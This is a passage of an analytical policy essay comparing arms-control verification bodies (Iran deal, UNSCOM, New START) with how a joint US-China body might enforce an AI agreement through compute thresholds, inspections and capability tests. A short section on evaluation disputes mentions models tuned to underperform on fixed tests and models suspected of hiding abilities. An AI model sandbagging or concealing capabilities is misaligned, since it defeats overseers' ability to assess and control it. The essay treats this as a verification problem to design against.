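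That procedure allowed 15 days for the Commission and another 15 for foreign ministers. A three-member advisory board could give a non-binding opinion in parallel, and the Commission then had five days to consider it. After that, a participant that still considered the problem serious could notify the Security Council. UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. The process from the IAEA's access request to the return of sanctions could therefore take 89 days (24 + 35 + 30) without extensions.

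The JCPOA participants allowed extensions to the dispute timeline. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the European states triggered the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020 and that the timeline became indefinite on 4 February. The European states did not notify the Security Council until August 2025. UN sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China denied that this was lawful.

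The United States had tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020, arguing that it still counted as a "participant" for this purpose two years after leaving the deal. Most Security Council members disagreed, and the Council took no action. The deal gave no one the power to decide what "participant" meant.

As far as is publicly known, the IAEA never started the 24-day process. When Iran refused it access to two sites in early 2020, the agency relied on its older rights under the Additional Protocol. In June its Board called on Iran to cooperate, and Iran agreed in August. Inspectors waited about seven months instead of 24 days, but they could still hope to find uranium particles, which are hard to clean away completely.

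### Iraq

Inspectors in Iraq had stronger powers than any of these five bodies could have given them. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. In August the Council demanded unrestricted access to any site the inspectors chose. The Council could act if nine of its 15 members voted in favour and no permanent member vetoed, and it could impose sanctions or authorise force.

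At first the Council backed the inspectors firmly. In September 1991 Iraqi forces surrounded 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park because the team would not give back documents on the nuclear weapons programme. After four days of pressure from the Council, Iraq let them leave with the papers. In July 1992 Iraq kept a team waiting outside the agriculture ministry for more than two weeks, and when inspectors entered under a compromise, they found nothing. In January 1993 American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraqi targets after Iraq had, among other things, obstructed UNSCOM's flights. Under this pressure UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions.

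The Council's unity did not last. In October 1997 it threatened Iraqi officials with a travel ban for obstructing inspections, but five members, including France, Russia and China, abstained. Iraq expelled the American inspectors a few weeks later. In February 1998 the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated special rules for eight presidential sites, with diplomats accompanying the inspectors. By the end of October Iraq had stopped cooperating altogether. UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes without a new vote in the Council. Inspectors did not return for almost four years.

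Oversight in Iraq was limited mainly by the parties' will. The Security Council had all the legal powers it needed and used them while its permanent members agreed. The design also contributed to the failure, because the embargo on Iraqi oil would end only when the Council accepted that Iraq had disarmed, and a single veto could keep it in place. In March 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. Iraq could still be punished for refusing access, but it could no longer count on sanctions relief if it cooperated.

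### Russia and New START

New START's commission had almost no powers when Russia refused inspections. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and not resumed, and the commission had last met in October 2021. In August 2022 Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt from inspection, complaining that Western sanctions made it harder for its inspectors to travel to the United States. The two sides arranged to discuss this in Cairo at the end of November, but Russia called off the meeting the day before it was due to start.

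In its January 2023 report to Congress, the US State Department also counted Russia's failure to attend the commission as a violation. This was one party's opinion, because the commission could not reach a finding without Russia. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

The treaty allowed withdrawal with three months' notice and a statement of reasons, but it had no provision for suspension. By suspending its participation, Russia avoided inspections without formally leaving. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia justified it by citing American hostility over Ukraine and a dispute about converted launchers and bombers, a question of interpretation that the commission had left open for five years.

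The United States still had satellites, but they could not show how many warheads each missile carried. In early 2025 the State Department told Congress that Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads during parts of 2024, but that it could not be sure.

New START took effect on 5 February 2011 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2010) for a term of ten years, with one extension of up to five. The United States and Russia used the full extension in 2021, so the treaty had to end in February 2026. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe its numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections, and the treaty expired with no successor.

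Both the commission's design and a lack of political will limited what it could do. Russia could stop it from working by staying away, and no court or outside member could rule on whether the suspension was lawful. A tribunal might have denied Russia its legal argument, and a deadline for settling disputes might have removed one of its grievances. But neither would have opened a Russian missile base to American inspectors while the two governments were on opposite sides of a war.

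## How much judgement a joint AI body should have

New START's commission never settled whether converted bombers still counted towards the treaty's limits, and nobody had the power to decide who was a "participant" in the Iran deal. Negotiators of an AI agreement could try to avoid such deadlocks by writing rules so exact that a joint body has little left to decide. Or they could let the body decide whatever the text leaves open.

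Once both governments accept the records of a run, they can establish by arithmetic alone whether it used more than 10^26 operations. Deciding whether a model that can break into 30% of test networks is too dangerous to release takes substantive judgement, because no measurement settles it. Most agreements would involve both kinds of question, so negotiators have to choose who answers each one and what happens if those people can't agree.

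### The case for fixed rules

1. Fixed rules are predictable, so laboratories and governments know in advance what they may do.
2. A body with less to decide gives its members fewer chances to block decisions for political reasons.
3. Inspectors need to see fewer secrets to apply a fixed test than to form an opinion.
4. So the parties should settle as much as possible in the text.

Fixed numerical limits have the advantage of being predictable. A laboratory planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations can easily tell that it is below a threshold of 10^26. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over vaguer wording. They wrote this draft treaty for MIRI to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental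 task. The draft also avoids having to judge motives by presuming that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

But measurements can be unreliable even when the limit is a fixed number. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding that limit, while many seismologists thought American officials had overestimated the size of the explosions because they misjudged how well Soviet rock carried the shock. A predictable rule also lets a developer stop just below the limit, for instance at 9.9 × 10^25 operations.

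Fixed rules can make it harder for a government to block the joint body's work. An automatic trigger for inspections, for instance, needs no accusation or vote. But someone still has to establish that the trigger's conditions were met, so a government can obstruct by disputing the readings or refusing to appoint the people who check them. It may also fight harder over the agreement's text, knowing it won't get another chance. Daley warns in War on the Rocks that opponents may disguise demands meant to kill an agreement as engineering requirements.

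On secrecy, Harack and colleagues point out that engineers can verifiably wipe a computer's memory after a check, but not a person's. They describe a range of options, from fully automated checks to human assessors with wide freedom to explore. The inspecting side trusts automated checks somewhat less than human assessors, while the inspected side worries more about the assessors because of what they will remember. In one compromise, assessors would see only the data that the inspected side agreed to show them, and would report one bit per judgement, compliant or not. For the most sensitive material, assessors might have to live and work for years at a site with no outside connection.

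A yes-or-no answer protects secrets but is a poor basis for settling a dispute, because the accused government can't rebut a finding that comes without reasons and the accuser can't use it to persuade anyone else. Harack and colleagues also see a role for people when an automated check flags a problem, so some human judgement returns when the stakes are highest.

### The case for discretion

1. AI changes faster than governments can amend a treaty.
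2. The same chips and models have civilian and military uses, so physical facts alone don't show whether an activity is harmful.
3. Governments fear what a model can do, and no fixed measure tracks that reliably.
4. So someone must have the power to judge cases that the text did not foresee.

Shaw and colleagues stress the speed of change, as do Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who conclude that inspection procedures would need continuous revision. But a rule can change without anyone exercising discretion. Negotiators could write a schedule that lowers the threshold every year, much as some tax thresholds rise with inflation. Discretion isn't necessarily fast either, since a council of two that needs both votes can take as long to change a number as two governments take to amend a treaty.

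Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that, because of dual use, inspectors must judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present. A compute threshold avoids this judgement unless the agreement allows exemptions. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body may exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its head considers safe, and may even allow them large runs that are normally banned. A model that designs medicines might also help someone design a toxin, so officials deciding on exemptions would still have to judge danger.

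The argument about capability is the most persuasive, but it supports less discretion than it seems to. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished system can do. They limit it by compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. A committee with more discretion couldn't predict them either. It could judge better after training, by testing the model, but someone could already have copied the model by then. This suggests using a fixed threshold to choose which training runs to watch and which models to test, and leaving people to interpret the results.

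Discretion also lets governments judge by their own interests. An American official may see a Chinese model's hacking skill as a threat and the same skill in an American model as useful for defence.

### Designs in between

A joint body could adjust the threshold within preset limits. In the US-China example, the secretariat might choose any figure between 2 × 10^25 and 10^26 in the first year, but need both governments' consent to go outside that range. This resembles New START's rule that its commission could change procedures but not substantive obligations. The default matters as much as the range. If the threshold stays the same unless both governments agree to lower it, the one that benefits from delay can block the change by doing nothing. The government that wants a higher figure would have to persuade the other if the threshold instead fell automatically unless both agreed to stop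 it.

Automatic triggers start an inquiry without anyone having to decide to. They work best for steps that are easy to reverse, such as preserving records, asking a question or sending an inspector. Pausing a cluster of 50,000 chips for a week would cost about $17 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, so even a pause that short should probably require stronger evidence than one odd reading. Sanctions are harder to undo, and governments are unlikely to let a sensor reading trigger them automatically.

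Experts could establish the facts and leave the governments to judge whether there has been a breach. A panel might report that a cluster performed between 0.9 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^26 operations, with 90% confidence. Washington and Beijing might disagree about whether this showed a violation or a measurement error, but they would at least be arguing about the same range. Daley proposes a jointly trusted panel for sensitive assessments of how well verification works. It would keep its methods secret but release its conclusions and their uncertainty. Its tests would cover threats agreed in advance, have disclosed funding and be independently replicated. Separating fact-finding from decisions about consequences also gives governments less reason to pressure the experts. The separation is never complete, because the experts' assumptions about how efficiently the chips were working can move the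 range above or below the threshold.

An expiry date makes it safer to give the body a power, because a government that dislikes how the body uses it can wait for it to expire. But a government can also wait out a sensible decision, so the agreement has to specify what applies afterwards. If a threshold expires and no limit replaces it, the government that wants to train larger models gains from deadlock. Both governments have a reason to negotiate if a stricter threshold takes effect instead.

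### What four proposals would assign to a body

| Proposal | What the body could do | What governments would decide | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daley's technical secretariat | Compare chip records with inventories and request managed access | What counts as a significant breach, and the consequences, in advance | Who judges ambiguous evidence |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues' treaty organisation | Monitor continuously and inspect when an anomaly appears | Whether to request further inspections | How sensitive the triggers are, and who finds a breach |
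| Harack and colleagues' verification scheme | Run agreed checks in a secured facility, with human assessors if needed | How much certainty they need, and what assessors may see | How to treat computing that the checks don't cover |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Change thresholds for 30 days, pause training runs and approve training methods | Almost everything else, with a veto for each council member | What happens when the council can't agree |

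In War on the Rocks, Daley gives the secretariat in the US-China example the narrowest role of the four. Agreeing on the consequences of a breach in advance would prevent some arguments later, but this depends on the facts fitting a category the negotiators anticipated. He acknowledges that cryptography can't determine how much risk a government should accept or whom it should trust to judge unclear evidence.

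Andersson Sundén and colleagues want to create a new organisation rather than add to the IAEA's duties. They would model it on the chemical weapons inspectorate, especially in how it involves industry, and model its sensors on the global network that monitors for nuclear tests. This design suits an agreement with many members. Their automatic triggers determine when inspectors go, but not what happens if the inspection is inconclusive.

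Harack and colleagues leave the standard of proof to governments, because no past agreement has been perfectly verifiable. They illustrate the choice with a system that works flawlessly but covers 80% of a country's computing hardware. Whether the other 20% matters depends on why the parties made the agreement. In the US-China example it would matter a great deal, since a fifth of either country's chips could probably complete many runs above the threshold.

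Scher and colleagues' draft has the most detailed rules. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations, far below the threshold in the US-China example. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors may refuse. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, oversees a technical body. The Council decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

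The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This period is shorter than the 58-day run at the 50,000-chip cluster, so a government that opposed the change could delay the run by a month and then let it continue. The draft is also somewhat unclear about whether a Council member could use its general veto during the 30 days.

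The technical body can also pause a run if monitoring shows "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour. The draft doesn't define "worrisome", which gives the body wide discretion on paper. But the United States and China could apparently each veto a pause at one of their own laboratories. Either could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory, because the Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an accused state can't stop an inspection alone.

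Scher and colleagues accept these vetoes because they expect each government to rely on its own analysis. The technical body must therefore give both governments everything it learns, unfiltered. If a government concludes that someone is trying to build superintelligence, the draft allows it to take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. The Council reviews these actions afterwards, but it presumably couldn't condemn a member that voted in its own favour.

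The draft's most dangerous feature is that it gives the joint body little power to resolve a disagreement between the two strongest members, then authorises either to act on its own view. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and that short deadlines may persuade governments to wait for a ruling. But the Council has no deadline for ruling and may never do so.

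### When a given capability needs less compute

If better algorithms and data improve training efficiency by a factor *g* each year, a compute threshold *T* must fall to *T*/*g*^*t* after *t* years to cover the same capability. If *g* is 3, a threshold of 10^26 operations must fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 3.7 × 10^24 after three.

Scher and colleagues take the factor of 3 from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. That study estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, or a gain of about 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Dario Amodei guessed about 4 times a year in January 2025. Later that year, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT argued that most of the measured gain appears only in large models. In small models, they could account for less than a hundredfold improvement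 between 2012 and 2023, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

These estimates all predate METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If efficiency gains have sped up as much, a yearly factor of 3 becomes 9, because doubling the pace of exponential growth squares the yearly factor. METR measured benchmark scores rather than efficiency, so 9 is a possibility to plan for and not an estimate.

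| Yearly efficiency gain | Threshold after one year | Threshold after three years | Chips needed to reach the three-year threshold in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9,500 |
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,500 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 |
| 5.3 times | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 215 |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 44 |

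The last column uses the same chip speed as the earlier estimate of 32,000 chips for a run of 10^26. Lowering the threshold can't work indefinitely, because the clusters inspectors need to find eventually become too small to find easily. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. With a yearly gain of 3, inspectors would need to find clusters of about 1,000 chips after about three years.

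Members of a joint body might even disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. Belfield says the 10^26 threshold in domestic regulation should rise over time so that it covers only a few of the most advanced systems. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. A threshold that kept pace with this growth would rise from 10^26 to at least 4 × 10^26 in a year, while a constant-capability threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^25. An instruction to "keep the threshold up to date" would therefore let the body choose between figures more than ten times apart.

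Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what the agreement is for. If governments fear that a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, will spread to more laboratories, the threshold should fall. If they mainly want warning of a rival's most advanced model, a rising threshold might be enough. Negotiators should make this choice and leave the secretariat to estimate the rate.

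An adjustable preset schedule would handle this case better than a fixed number or full discretion. The schedule could assume a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and experts could recommend a different figure after testing what models trained with known amounts of compute can do. Scher and colleagues' draft provides for such tests. The schedule would still need an emergency power for sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years' progress at the average rate.

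Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. If this worked, the threshold could stay fixed for longer, but much of the discretion would move to the control of research. Officials would have to judge which research "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), which is harder to define than a number of operations. The draft gives this task to a research division that can also revise the categories of restricted research, subject to the usual vetoes.

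### A run split across firms

Adding up all the operations works well when several companies train the same weights in turn, but less well when one model learns from another's output. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and company B then trains a new model with 3 × 10^25, using output from A's model for 40% of its training data.

If A's operations count in full, B's model has used 1.1 × 10^26 operations and exceeds the threshold. If they don't count, it has used 3 × 10^25. If they count in proportion to the data, the total is 6.2 × 10^25. All three rules are precise, but none is obviously right. Counting A's operations in full would cover many harmless models, because text written by AI is now common on the internet. Not counting them would create an easy loophole.

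A presumption would be a reasonable compromise. The earlier operations could count in full whenever more than a tenth of the new model's data came from a single declared model, unless the developer convinced an expert panel that the new model had gained little from it. The developer would have to provide the evidence, and the panel would have only a narrow question to answer.

Under the draft treaty, discretion can close a gap in a fixed rule. The treaty bans any run of more than 10^23 operations that further trains a model built before the treaty. As worded, this limit applies to each run separately, so three companies could take turns training such a model with 9 × 10^22 operations each, for a total of 2.7 × 10^23, without breaking it. But each run would need the inspectors' approval because it exceeds 10^22 operations, so either country could refuse the second one. The same power would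 let a government obstruct a rival's harmless research without giving a reason.

### A dispute over a model's full ability

Suppose the agreement bars the release of any model that can complete more than 40% of a set of test break-ins. The laboratory measures 22%. Inspectors give the model better tools and measure 45%. The laboratory objects that ordinary users wouldn't have those tools.

The text could avoid this dispute by fixing the tools, the number of attempts and the computing budget. But the laboratory could then tune the model to do badly under those conditions. The result could also become outdated. Scher and colleagues note that new ways of prompting may make an old model perform much better.

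A success is stronger evidence than a failure, so the two measurements should not be given equal weight. The agreement could instead count the highest score that either side obtains and the other can reproduce. If the laboratory can reproduce the inspectors' 45%, it would not be allowed to release the model, even if it objects to the tools.

Models that score just below the limit could cross it as methods improve. If better methods typically raise scores by half within a year, a model that scores 27% today could reach the 40% limit. Experts can estimate that growth from past tests, but governments have to choose the safety margin, because a larger one keeps more harmless models off the market. An automated check that released only a pass or a fail would not show which models are close to the limit, since models scoring 5% and 39% would both pass.

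Daley's secretariat would have no part in this dispute because it monitors compute. Scher and colleagues' technical body would run the tests itself and give officials only a summary. It might be better for experts from both countries to publish the agreed score, any dissenting estimates and the methods each side tried, as far as secrecy allows. If half the experts thought the model was hiding an ability, the governments would at least know that before deciding.

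### An ambiguous incident

The power meters at a declared cluster of 50,000 chips stop for nine days. The operator blames a faulty software update, which also erased the logs. Inspectors find nothing suspicious, but they can't reconstruct what the chips did.

At the speed used earlier, the cluster could have performed at most about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in nine days, less than a sixth of the 10^26 threshold. Hiding a run that reached the threshold would take seven failures of that length. A fixed limit on the total length of failures each year would therefore work better than an inquiry into each operator's honesty.

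That limit would have to change with the threshold. If the threshold falls by a factor of three each year, it will be 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, and the cluster could reach it in about six and a half days. A nine-day failure that would be tolerable in the first year could then hide an entire run.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the accused government must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If the Council then calls for an inspection, the government must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but it can block the call by voting against it. The draft also requires operators to switch off chips whenever the technical body can't get enough assurance about their use, which resolves doubt in favour of safety. Switching off chips for every broken meter would be expensive, and a Council member could apparently veto a switch-off of its own chips.

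The body may not need to decide whether the failure was deliberate. Daley argues in War on the Rocks that an agreement needs a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, because detection comes too late to serve as a warning if someone has already trained and copied the model. The first failure could lead to more frequent visits, the second to a resident inspector, and the third to a limit on the cluster's connections until the meters work reliably. An honest operator might resent these measures but could accept them without admitting guilt. The governments would still have to judge intent before imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement.

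### A powers clause in plain words

For the US-China example, the clause might read as follows. The figures are again illustrative.

1. The threshold starts at 10^26 operations and falls to a third of its previous value each year, unless both governments agree on another figure.
2. If a panel with equal numbers of experts from each country recommends it by a two-thirds vote, the secretariat may raise or lower the threshold by up to half for 90 days. It may not repeat the change without both governments' consent.
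3. The threshold in force on the day a run starts applies to that run for six months.
4. The panel shall report disputed facts within 20 days, with a range of uncertainty and any dissent. It shall not decide whether there has been a breach.
5. Missing records or unexplained computing above the agreed limit shall automatically lead to preservation of the remaining records, a question and, if the answer is inadequate, a visit. Neither government may block these steps.
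6. Each government shall judge for itself whether there has been a breach, but shall wait ten days after the panel's report before suspending any of its own duties.
7. The secretariat's power to adjust the threshold expires after two years unless both governments renew it. The yearly reduction continues.
8. If the threshold falls below 5 × 10^24, the governments shall meet within 30 days to decide whether inspectors can still enforce it.

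With a six-member panel, the two-thirds rule in the second item means at least one expert must vote with the other country's three. Neither country can therefore change the threshold alone, but the rule works only if the experts can disagree with their own governments without losing their jobs.

The fifth item would meet the most resistance, because it requires each government to accept an inspection it might want to stop. Even Scher and colleagues, who favour a much stricter agreement, would let the United States and China veto challenge inspections on their own territory. The two governments might accept automatic visits to data centres that serve ordinary customers long before they accept them to clusters used by their armed forces.
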